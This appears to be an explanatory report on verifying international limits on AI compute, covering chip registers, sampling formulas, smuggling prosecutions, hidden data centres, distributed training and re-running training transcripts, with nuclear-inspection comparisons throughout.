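The count would start at the factory. Instruments on the chip-making machines would record output, and inspectors would monitor the factory's purchases for undeclared materials. They might also guard the gates, as American and Soviet inspectors did at missile plants. At a data centre, inspectors would pick identifiers at random from the register and ask the operator to show them the matching chips. Each chip would have to stay at a site for a minimum period after arrival, so that the operator couldn't claim to have just shipped the ones inspectors asked for. Inspectors would also look for unregistered chips among the registered ones and watch the exits in case staff moved any during the visit.

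Much of the work of counting declared chips needs no new technology. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them into the data centres. Ansari judges that a chip registry needs engineering work but no fundamental research.

Counting whole chips avoids the measurement error that nuclear inspectors face. If the register lists 10,000 chips at a site and inspectors find 9,990, ten are missing. At the plutonium plant, the amount that could disappear unnoticed grows with the amount processed, but a larger data centre does not add measurement error to a chip count.

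Chips do break, though, so an operator could report working chips as broken and keep them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites research in which operators at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in the United States replaced about 0.45 per cent of 1,056 Nvidia chips a year. At that rate, operators would discard about 90,000 chips a year from a world stock of 20 million, more than half of the 160,000 in the earlier example of a restricted training run.

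Baker therefore has inspectors watch old chips being destroyed, or has the chips stored until they are obsolete. Storage would suit a limit that moves with the frontier. Under a fixed compute threshold, old chips stay useful, so inspectors would need to see them destroyed.

### Forged identifiers and altered chips

An identifier is useful only if it is on the chip it was registered to. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. As Avellar and Grunewald describe the indictment, the scheme involved shipping the real servers to China and setting up non-working replicas for inspectors, with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. An inspector who compared only serial numbers would have recorded every smuggled server as present.

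Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first, then confirming with cryptographic attestation. In attestation, the inspector sends a random number to a chip that is switched on, and the chip returns it signed with a secret key that no other chip has. A dummy server can't produce the signature. They also propose requiring owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours, where trained staff could examine them. The short deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time.

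Attestation also gives a rough location. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that responds within a millisecond must be within 150 kilometres of the server that sent the request. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million for developing the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of such servers. They also report that Nvidia is developing its own version. The method works only once a chip is installed and connected, so it doesn't cover chips in warehouses or on lorries.

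All of this depends on keeping the key secret. If someone extracted it, another device could answer in the chip's place while the real chip worked elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart regard this as the main security problem for remote location checks. Identifiers based on tiny, random variations in each chip's manufacture might be harder to copy, but Ansari says they need more research. Rival governments would also have to trust the company that installs the keys, which would be Nvidia for most of the world's chips and Huawei for many of China's. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for features built into chips.

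Altered chips cause a different error, in which the number of chips is right but their description is wrong. An owner might disable a built-in meter or make a chip run faster than its registered speed. Baker proposes that inspectors examine a random sample for tampering, starting soon after production. His system has three layers of defence against tampering (inspections, cameras and human informants), compared with at least five against keeping chips at undeclared locations. This weaker protection may be enough for an agreement that only limits where chips are, but it would be a serious gap in one that relied on the chips to report their own use.

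### Chips sold before the register existed

Inspectors can use a register to track new chips from the factory, but they need a starting count of the chips already in use. The IAEA faced a similar problem in South Africa, which had dismantled its six uranium bombs by the time it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the programme two years later. Inspectors could measure the uranium South Africa declared, but they also had to establish whether the country had ever made more.

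The IAEA checked South Africa's declaration by reconstructing production at the enrichment plant from its old operating records. All the uranium-235 that entered the plant had to leave in either the product or the depleted waste, so the records of feed, product and waste had to agree. Inspectors at first found apparent discrepancies, but after a long investigation the IAEA concluded that the amount the plant could have produced was consistent with the amount declared. South Africa's close cooperation and detailed records helped the inspectors, but the result still had a margin of error.

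Inspectors could probably reconstruct chip production at least as well. Factories record how many silicon wafers they process and how many working chips they get from each. Each model of AI chip uses a known number of high-bandwidth memory stacks, so inspectors could compare a factory's figures with deliveries from the three main memory suppliers. For Huawei's chips, they would need the same records from Chinese factories and an account of the foreign memory Huawei stockpiled.

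It would be harder to establish where the chips are now. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, enough for six of the 160,000-chip training runs at once. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres, which covers only large sites visible in public sources, accounts for 15 per cent of the chips.

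Governments could count chips better than outside researchers because they can demand sales records, but those records have gaps. Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server makers and distributors, and the distributors supply many small resellers around the world. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the records of the US agency that administers export controls show cumulative shipments, and its general record-keeping rules don't require companies to keep inventory logs. A chip exported to Singapore in 2023 may have broken, changed hands or left the country since then.

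Inspectors could use factory and sales records to work out how many chips they have to find, but they would need the current owners to declare them. Buyers of smuggled chips would have a reason not to declare theirs, so negotiators might have to offer an amnesty.

The difficulty also depends on the size of the smallest group of chips that owners must declare. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes prohibiting anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which many universities and small companies can afford. The proposal would use mandatory reporting, supply-chain records, police work and intelligence to find existing chips. Moving the chips into fewer buildings would make later counts much easier,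 but inspectors would have to find the chips first.

### How many chips inspectors would have to check

Once there is a reliable register, inspectors don't have to look at every chip on it. Suppose it lists N chips and M of them have gone missing. A randomly chosen chip is present with probability 1 − M/N, so the chance that k independent checks all find the chip in place is (1 − M/N)^k. To detect the violation with probability p, inspectors need enough checks to reduce that chance to 1 − p. Solving for the number of checks gives Baker's formula:

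checks per year = F × log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N),

where F is the number of rounds of checks in a year, p is the desired probability of detection, M is the number of chips needed for a serious violation, and N is the total number from which inspectors draw the sample.

Baker calculated how many checks inspectors would need for a stock of 2.5 billion chips, a deliberately high figure chosen to test whether inspections would remain manageable after enormous growth. With one round of inspections a year and a 90 per cent chance of detection, they would need 580,000 checks if a violation required 10,000 chips and 58,000 if it required 100,000.

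Today's stock is much easier to cover. If N is 20 million and M is 160,000, then 0.8 per cent of the chips are missing, and about 290 checks give a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one gap. Smaller violations require many more:

| Chips missing from a register of 20 million | Checks per round for 90% detection | Checks per round for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 160,000 | 290 | 570 |
| 41,000 | 1,100 | 2,200 |
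| 10,000 | 4,600 | 9,200 |
| 1,000 | 46,000 | 92,000 |

The second row matters because about 41,000 of the chips Nvidia is shipping in 2026 have as much computing power as 160,000 H100s. Inspectors should therefore check new, fast chips more often than old ones. They also can't wait a year between rounds, because the example run takes only 90 days. Four rounds a year would take about 1,150 checks at the first row's rate, and monthly rounds would take about 3,400.

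The formula doesn't account for honest mistakes. If one registered chip in a thousand were in the wrong place because of clerical errors, a round of 290 checks would find at least one chip missing about a quarter of the time, even with no cheating. Chip accounts can therefore have unexplained differences, as nuclear accounts do. But chip inspectors can resolve them more simply than nuclear inspectors can resolve a measurement error. They can ask the operator to find the chip, or draw a larger second sample, which would distinguish an error rate of 0.1 per cent from a loss of 0.8 per cent.

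Random checks can't detect chips that were never registered, and finding a chip in its place doesn't show what it has been used to compute. The checks also fail if the owner can limit which chips inspectors can choose. If an agreement exempted military data centres, for example, a government could list all 160,000 missing chips as being in them. An owner could also present the same chips twice by moving them between sites, unless inspectors visited the sites simultaneously or sealed the racks. If the owner replaced half of the missing chips with convincing fakes, inspectors would need twice as many checks for the same chance of finding one missing.

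### What the inspections would cost

In 2023 Baker compared the output that the nuclear energy and AI industries would lose to inspections. He put nuclear energy sales at 0.4 per cent of gross world product and assumed that an average facility loses two days of production a year to inspectors, which gives a loss of 0.002 per cent of gross world product. For AI he assumed that a violation takes 10,000 chips for a year, and that every check puts 100 chips out of use for a day. He also made the extreme assumption that AI chips generate all of the world's output. This gave a loss of 0.006 per cent, about three times the nuclear figure. He describes these calculations as extremely rough.

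This estimate holds even if the number of chips grows, because the number of checks needed for a violation of a given size rises in proportion to the stock, and inspectors always examine the same share of it. With M at 160,000 and four rounds a year, the same method gives 1,150 checks, which would take up 115,000 chip-days. That is equivalent to leaving 315 of the world's 20 million chips idle all year, or about 0.0016 per cent, slightly less than the figure for nuclear inspections.

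Baker's assumption of 100 chips per check is more doubtful. In a large training run, many thousands of chips constantly exchange results, and removing one can stall the others. If a check stopped a job on 100,000 chips for one hour, it would lose about 4,200 chip-days, about forty times as much as Baker allowed. Operators could avoid most of this loss by substituting a spare, as they already do when a chip fails, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the inspecting agency keep a reserve of spares. Baker also assumed that inspectors could monitor chip factories without interrupting production, and warned that costs could otherwise be much higher.

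Baker cited estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centres, compared with about 2,900 IAEA field inspections a year. Koopmanschap and Barten cite another 2023 estimate, by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 H100s. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. These figures include many data centres without AI chips, but they leave out three years of rapid construction.

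Routine checks would remain manageable even if the number of sites has multiplied. Inspectors checking a random sample of 290 chips would visit at most 290 sites, so four rounds would need no more than 1,150 visits, well below the IAEA's annual total. Maintaining cameras and seals would add to this work. The first inventory would take far more work, because inspectors can't rely on a sample until they have checked that the register is complete. At the IAEA's present rate of inspection, visiting each of 10,000 to 30,000 sites once would take three to ten years.

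## Finding chips and sites that were not declared

Even a perfect count of declared chips would miss any that a government left off its declaration. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the search for hidden clusters of chips as a separate task. They argue that a verification system is only about as strong as its weakest part, because a government that wants to cheat will pick the method that inspectors are least likely to detect. Nuclear history fits this argument, since states that cheated mostly left their declared material alone and built undeclared facilities elsewhere.

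### The record of secret nuclear programmes

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked its declared reactor fuel at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. During the 1980s Iraq secretly worked on enriching uranium in other buildings at Tuwaitha and began installing enrichment machines at a second site, Tarmiya. The inspectors had no routine right to enter buildings that Iraq had not declared. They uncovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave them the power to search the country. In June 1991 a team photographed lorries carrying away the magnets used for enrichment, while Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

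Iraq had also hidden the power supply. David Kay, who led inspection teams in 1991, later wrote that an underground cable fed the main building at Tarmiya from a 150-megawatt substation several kilometres away. That is enough power for a data centre with more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that its board approved in 1997 and each state may choose to accept. A state that accepts it declares its uranium mines, its enrichment research, the factories that make centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site, in addition to the material and plants covered by ordinary safeguards. Inspectors can visit these places at short notice, usually 24 hours, and take samples to look for undeclared work. The older agreements allowed "special inspections" of suspect sites in principle, but Baker notes that investigating such a site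 is politically much easier under the protocol.

Baker found that the older safeguards repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, although each weapons programme was discovered or abandoned before it produced a bomb. He found no known major failure where the Additional Protocol applied. This record is encouraging, but it rests on only a few known attempts to cheat, and the states that worry inspectors most can refuse the protocol. North Korea and Syria never accepted it, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

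Most discoveries of undeclared nuclear activity began with information from outside the IAEA. An Iranian exile group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France exposed a second Iranian plant, dug into a mountain at Fordow. Israel bombed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and the IAEA received American intelligence about it only the following year. The main exception is North Korea, where the agency's own laboratory analysis showed in 1992 that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted.

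Intelligence can also be wrong. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US government said that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. IAEA inspectors visited the suspected sites and found no evidence of this, and searches after the invasion proved them right. An AI inspectorate would probably likewise need governments with satellites and agents to supply leads, and inspectors with a right of entry to check them. Baker and colleagues say that giving an international agency its own spies would create a new espionage risk for member states. They suggest that in an agreement between the United States and China, other countries could rely on each rival's interest in catching the other cheating.

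Inspectors can also lose sight of material they have already measured. Until June 2025 the IAEA regularly inspected Iran's enrichment plants and kept precise figures for their output. It estimated that on 13 June, when Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Nine days later the United States bombed sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, and in July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. Inspectors later returned to some undamaged facilities but not to the bombed ones. By November 2025 the IAEA was reporting that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" about the stock, meaning that it could no longer use its last measurements to establish where the uranium was or what condition it was in.

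The IAEA had lost track of Iran's centrifuges earlier. Iran withheld camera recordings starting in 2021 and had cameras removed in 2022, and the agency later said it could not reconstruct how many centrifuges Iran had made. Centrifuges are the closer parallel to AI chips, because factories can keep producing both after inspectors leave. A register of chips would go out of date in the same way if a government suspended inspectors' access.

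Chips would be harder to move out of sight than Iran's uranium, which fits in cylinders that a few cars could carry. The 160,000 H100s in the earlier example of a restricted training run weigh about 2,600 tonnes in Nvidia's standard eight-chip servers, which is more than a hundred lorry-loads. Hidden chips also need power to be useful, whereas uranium can sit in a tunnel for decades without losing its value as a weapons material.

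### Physical signs of a hidden site

Enrichment and reprocessing plants leave microscopic particles behind. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories measure the isotopes in particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across to find how far the uranium was enriched. In 2003 Iran kept inspectors out of the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran, for months and renovated it before letting them take samples. The cloths still picked up highly enriched uranium. The result needed interpreting because some of the particles had arrived with second-hand centrifuge parts that Iran had bought abroad, but it proved that Iran's account of the workshop was false.

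Unlike nuclear material, chips leave no residue that inspectors could use to identify past activity. If an owner empties a data centre before inspectors arrive, the inspectors may find racks, cables and cooling pipes, but they cannot work out from the dust which chips were there or what the chips calculated. They would have to catch the site in use or find records of its use.

A large cluster is much more conspicuous than a centrifuge plant while it's running. A centrifuge plant uses roughly 50 to 200 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit, depending on the quality of its machines. Making enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb in a year therefore takes about 30 to 110 kilowatts, an ordinary load for a commercial building. Scher and Thiergart put the demand of 5,000 H100s at about 6 megawatts, so 160,000 of them need about 190 megawatts, well over a thousand times as much as the centrifuges.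 The site has to remove all that energy as heat, and its buildings, power lines and cooling equipment take many months to build.

For this reason the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists detectability among the main arguments for basing verification on compute. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, likewise considers data centres of frontier scale too large to hide from satellites and monitors of the power grid. Smaller sites are a different matter:

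| Size of cluster | Approximate power | Published judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 20 kilowatts | Undetectable from heat or electricity use (Rahman) |
| 5,000 H100s | 6 megawatts | A state could probably hide it (Scher and Thiergart) |
| 100,000 H100s | 120 megawatts | Probably detectable (Scher and Thiergart) |

These judgements are based on power demand, not on trials in which one team hid a cluster and another searched for it. They leave a wide gap between 5,000 and 100,000 chips, and the middle one assumes that a government is working hard to hide the cluster. Six megawatts is about what 5,500 American homes use, and Scher and Thiergart point out that many existing data centres have enough power to take in a cluster of this size. When they wrote in 2024, more than 80 per cent of data-centre electricity went to work other than AI. If a known data centre has always used 20 megawatts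 and a third of that load is now AI chips, a satellite image gives an analyst little reason for suspicion.

Electricity use is also an ambiguous sign. Ansari rates power monitoring as ready now, but only for coarse detection, because weather models and other scientific computing can produce similar demand. He found no published study of how often it would raise false alarms. He cites the training of BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, which used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That averages 150 kilowatts, far too little to stand out. Power data would therefore help much less in verifying a treaty with a low compute threshold than one that restricted only the largest runs.

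Secret data centres also become harder to detect by their power use over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing power chips deliver per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. After three years, a cluster equal to 160,000 H100s would need about 47 megawatts instead of 190. They conclude that inspectors should search for secret data centres but rely mainly on tracking chips from the factory.

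A government could hide a data centre from satellites by putting it underground or under water, but this can expose it in other ways. Baker and colleagues note that few companies have built underwater data centres, and their employees or records could reveal the project. Suppliers of transformers, cooling systems and networking equipment could also reveal an ordinary site, because they know where they sent the equipment. At declared data centres, inspectors could look for hidden rooms by comparing floor plans with the building during construction, as they do at nuclear plants.

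The people who work on AI projects may be the best source of information about undeclared chips and sites. Baker and colleagues count 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, excluding most of the people who built and maintained the data centres. They propose regular meetings between inspectors and staff, so that a government couldn't easily stop an employee from reporting a violation. A violator might still keep the work secret with a small, loyal and closely watched team, and the number of people needed could fall as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

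### Chip smuggling under US export controls

The one large real-world test of whether AI chips can disappear began in October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Smugglers have been evading the restrictions ever since. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 they had brought in computing power equal to 660,000 H100s (90 per cent confidence interval 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of China's total. Even the low end is nearly twice the 160,000 chips in the earlier example.

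Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. On the export side, it added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered the total for allegations that might be false or overstated and raised it for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of grey-market sellers by the volume each one handled and added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports, which gave 700,000.

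The agreement between the two estimates is reassuring, but both involve a lot of guesswork. The export-side figure depends on what share of smuggling comes to light. Epoch AI used a central value of about 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but the available evidence isn't enough to tell whether the true share is closer to 10 or 80 per cent. The grey-market figure builds on a model from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In its announcement *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China*, CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024. A third estimate, by the newsletter ChinaTalk, of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 also starts from the CNAS figure, so the three results are less independent than they look.

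Researchers have also looked for restricted chips in online listings and trade statistics. For CNAS, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. They inferred from the sellers' claims that the total stock was around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though they called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Trade statistics offer firmer evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

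The largest prosecution is the Super Micro case, in which the alleged smugglers showed inspectors dummy servers. AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that a company in Southeast Asia ordered $2.5 billion of servers at the defendants' direction in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China. The same month, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, the FBI arrested three people who had allegedly signed false statements about the destination of an order for 750 servers worth about $170 million. By December, EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) had described five prosecutions involving apparently legitimate companies, relabelled goods and transit points in Southeast Asia.

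The check on Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, was closer to what a treaty inspector would do because it compared purchases with a physical count. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, whereas Nvidia's survey of Megaspeed's sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The comparison exposed a gap of about 50,000 chips but couldn't by itself show where they had gone, and Epoch AI allows that none of them may have reached China. In November 2026 the US government put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*.

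New US rules took effect the same month. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying company headquartered in the United States. The US government cited the risk that chips would be diverted. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An inspectorate would want both figures, because a data centre that uses much more power than its declared chips require may contain undeclared ones.

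The smuggling record suggests that detection may be too slow for a treaty. The alleged Super Micro shipments took place in 2024 and 2025, and the public learned of the charges in March 2026, whereas the training run in the earlier example takes 90 days. The record also shows that paperwork and occasional visits by the manufacturer are weak checks. One broker's order was so large that Nvidia staff had to inspect the site, yet Epoch AI still counts the 2,400 chips as smuggled.

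However, these smugglers had to deceive only one of the two governments. Epoch AI notes that selling the restricted chips is legal inside China, so sellers could advertise them online and buyers could install them in ordinary data centres. Under a treaty, China would have to stop this trade, and inspectors could visit the buyers. The smuggled chips are also spread among many owners. One seller told reporters that companies typically ordered 200 or 300 at a time, so the total is weak evidence of whether anyone could assemble 160,000 of them in secret.

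A government that decided to cheat would be harder to catch than a smuggler. It could order its customs service to falsify the import figures that researchers now use, and tell the police to leave the buyers alone. The evidence from China also does not help in judging whether the United States could hide chips, because American agencies could divert them from domestic suppliers without moving them across a border. Chinese negotiators would want that possibility addressed too.

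### Secret chip factories

A government might avoid the register by making its own chips in secret. A factory for advanced chips typically costs more than $20 billion. It needs vast clean rooms, large amounts of electricity and very pure water, and machines from a few manufacturers whose engineers help keep them running. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories worldwide that are necessary for AI chip production.

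China's experience suggests that secret production would be difficult. Huawei's output is still only a few per cent of Nvidia's, although it has the open support of its government, a large home market and access to some foreign equipment. A hidden factory would lack the advantages of operating openly but would still need production machines, spare parts, chemicals and high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors would track the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines, check deliveries of memory and specialised materials, and look for engineers who had left known factories without a clear new employer.

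Undeclared production at a declared factory seems a more realistic danger. About 60 chips the size of an H100 fit on one silicon wafer. If two-thirds of them work, 160,000 chips take 4,000 wafers. A Chinese factory might need several times as many wafers because its chips are slower. SemiAnalysis estimates 60,000 wafers a month for SMIC, and at that rate even 16,000 wafers would be only about 2 per cent of a year's output. A manager could try to record the extra wafers as failures or as another product. To catch this, inspectors could check the scrap and compare the factory records they would also use to reconstruct past production.

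Changing a chip design secretly inside a factory is also difficult. One interviewee with experience of chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people in the company would normally learn of a change to an existing design, because it has to pass through several levels of approval and physical tests.

A buyer could also use a false name to order chips from a legitimate factory. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes how the US rules of November 2026 address this risk. Factories and packaging companies now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer has approved or authorised status. A treaty could use a similar list of designers, but China would have to accept it for its own factories too.

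### Training spread over many small sites

A violator with enough chips could divide them among sites too small to attract attention. Developers normally keep the chips for a training run in one place because the chips exchange results so often. Newer methods let each group of chips work alone for a while and then send the other groups a compressed summary of its results. Researchers at Google and elsewhere are developing these methods for legitimate reasons, such as combining data centres that together need more power than any single grid could supply.

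Rahman built a simulator to estimate what it would cost to evade a treaty by spreading training across small sites. He used the strictest proposal he could find, the 16-H100 limit of Scher and colleagues, and assumed that the violator kept every site below that limit and had up to two years. The hardware for a run of 10^24 FLOP, the proposal's upper limit for training, would cost about $1.6 million. A run of 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the EU's extra duties begin, would cost about $31 million, roughly three times as much as training in one place. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $3.8 billion.

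So dispersal is cheap for small runs and very expensive for large ones. Between the last two figures, compute increases tenfold and cost more than a hundredfold, because the work done at separate sites diverges and more of it is wasted as the number of sites grows. Each small site also has limited memory, which restricts the size of the model. In Rahman's calculation, the dispersed run of 10^26 FLOP produces a model only about as good as one from an efficient central run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The earlier example of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is larger than any run in his results.

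The larger figures are uncertain. The biggest published dispersed training run that Rahman found used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 0.5% of 10^26. He derived the main efficiency estimates from experiments with at most 16 groups of chips. He thinks the extrapolation is generally pessimistic about the technology, but he also made some assumptions that favour the violator, including an unlimited supply of good training text. He is confident that dispersed training can exceed the existing and proposed thresholds, but much less confident about the exact cost above 10^26 FLOP.

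Inspectors would have little chance of finding such sites from their electricity use, and Rahman expects limits on internet speed and monitoring of traffic to fail as well. He has more confidence in tracking chips, because a dispersed run wastes computing power, so more chips would have to go missing from the register. Both Rahman and the proposal he tested come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that campaigns for a halt to the development of superhuman AI. MIRI has changed the proposal so that owners must also register any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s have. Its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes the change, which MIRI estimates nearly doubles the violator's costs and requires five times as many sites.

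At the upper end of Rahman's range, that would mean going from several thousand sites to tens of thousands. Technicians would have to set up and maintain every one, and a single informant or lucky inspection could lead to the rest. A centrifuge programme split among many buildings would also have to move uranium between them, whereas the training sites need only an internet connection, but either programme would be hard to keep secret if it depended on thousands of people. At the lower end, where a few dozen sites are enough for 10^25 FLOP, far fewer people might talk, and an inspectorate would have to rely mainly on knowing where the chips went when they left the factory.

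## Establishing what the chips computed

Inspectors who track every chip from the factory know where the chips are, but not what they are being used for. A developer could use the 160,000 H100s in the earlier example for 90 days to train a forbidden model or a permitted one, answer customers' questions, or forecast the weather, and the chips would look the same in each case. Unless an agreement banned the chips themselves, inspectors would have to tell these uses apart.

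### Physical dividing lines in nuclear inspection

Nuclear inspectors can often work out what an item is for by measuring it. Uranium-235 emits gamma rays of a known energy, so an inspector can hold a detector against a closed cylinder of uranium and estimate the enrichment, which is the share of the uranium that is uranium-235. A reading of about 90 per cent, rather than the 5 per cent expected of reactor fuel, points to weapons.

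Enrichment levels can also reveal misuse of declared machines. In January 2023, IAEA inspectors at Iran's Fordow plant found two groups of centrifuges connected in a way that Iran had not declared. Their samples contained particles enriched to 83.7 per cent, although Iran had declared enrichment only up to 60 per cent. Iran blamed unintended fluctuations. The inspectors couldn't prove intent, but they had physical evidence that the plant had exceeded its declared level.

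The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the longer-range SS-25. The two looked identical from the outside, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), but the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one. The plutonium in the warheads constantly emitted neutrons, which inspectors measured to tell the missiles apart without opening them.

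Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no comparable physical measurement that trained experts can check against an objective standard. Some researchers try to work out from a model's weights how it reaches its answers, but their methods are not yet reliable enough to settle a dispute between governments. The verifier of a compute limit only has to establish how much arithmetic the chips did and for which job. But a chip keeps no lasting record of its past work unless someone sets it up to keep one.

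### Snapshots, logs and re-running

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to create and check such records. It has four steps:

1. Firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip, occasionally takes a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory and calculates a hash of it. A hash is a short fingerprint, and changing even one weight produces a completely different one. The chip stores the hash or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust.
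2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, which includes the data, the code, the settings and a series of saved weights.
3. Inspectors read the logs of a random sample of chips and ask the developer which declared run produced each hash.
4. Inspectors choose random segments of the transcript and re-run them on a cluster of chips that both sides trust. Starting from one set of saved weights, they should arrive at the next.

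A chip can make its log tamper-evident by including the hash of the previous entry in each new one. Anyone who later edits or removes an entry then breaks the chain of hashes from that point on.

A hash that doesn't match any declared run is evidence of undeclared training. If a re-run matches, inspectors have evidence that the declared data and code produced the weights, and they can calculate the compute from the model's size and the amount of data.

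The formula used in the search for missing chips also gives the number of chips to sample. If each of the 160,000 chips in a secret run had logged at least one snapshot from it, reading the logs of 290 random chips would give a 90 per cent chance of finding a trace of the run.

The same arithmetic applies to the transcript. Inspectors would need to re-run 230 segments for a 90 per cent chance of catching a developer who falsified 1 per cent of them. If the transcript has 10,000 segments, they would be repeating 2.3 per cent of the training. For a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, that is about 10^25 FLOP, which would occupy 3,700 H100s for 90 days. Dividing the run into 100,000 segments would cut the work to a tenth, but the developer would have to save ten times as many sets of weights. At one terabyte each, the 100,000 sets would take up 100 petabytes, and resuming training from any of them requires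 further data.

The re-runs also need a place where neither side can cheat. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspectors supply and operate the machines while the developer controls the surrounding room and limits what information leaves it. Scher and Thiergart call such mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order".

The main technical weakness is that a developer who used its chips for a forbidden run could try to forge a transcript of a permitted run that never took place. The scheme builds on an earlier method called proof-of-learning, and Baker and colleagues note that inspectors would need extra tests to detect such forgeries. Shavit left the design of a secure and efficient protocol to future work. In April 2026 Ansari still classed this kind of proof as requiring research and development, his category for plausible ideas with no working prototype.

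Shavit offers no simple way to tell training from other work such as climate modelling, so an owner might describe a training run as a simulation. Inspectors could re-run parts of the claimed simulation too, if the owner let them see the code. Baker and colleagues also suggest common-sense checks, such as looking more closely at an AI company that claims to spend $1 billion of computing on weather forecasts. Cryptocurrency mining is easier to check, because anyone can confirm from the output that a miner did the work.

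### The limits of exact repetition

Past training runs seem easier to verify than past nuclear production, because anyone with the same code, data and starting weights can in principle repeat a run exactly. Nobody can run a reactor or an enrichment plant again to see what it produced. In South Africa, the IAEA had only old records to work from.

The same program often gives slightly different results each time it runs on the same chips. Computers round each number to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the total. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI training, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, but adding the two 1s first and then 256 gives 258. A chip has thousands of units working in parallel, and the order in which it combines their results can vary from run to run. These small differences build up as training continues.

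Inspectors could accept results that nearly match, but a cheat could exploit the tolerance. The alternative is to force the chips to perform every operation in a fixed order. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, reports that this made training exactly repeatable for a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s, and slowed it by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent. That slowdown is acceptable, but frontier runs use thousands of times as many chips. Developers of large models often split each layer's calculations between chips, which must then exchange results, and with current software a fixed order cuts the speed of that communication by 64 to 89 per cent. The paper proposes special software to avoid this loss.

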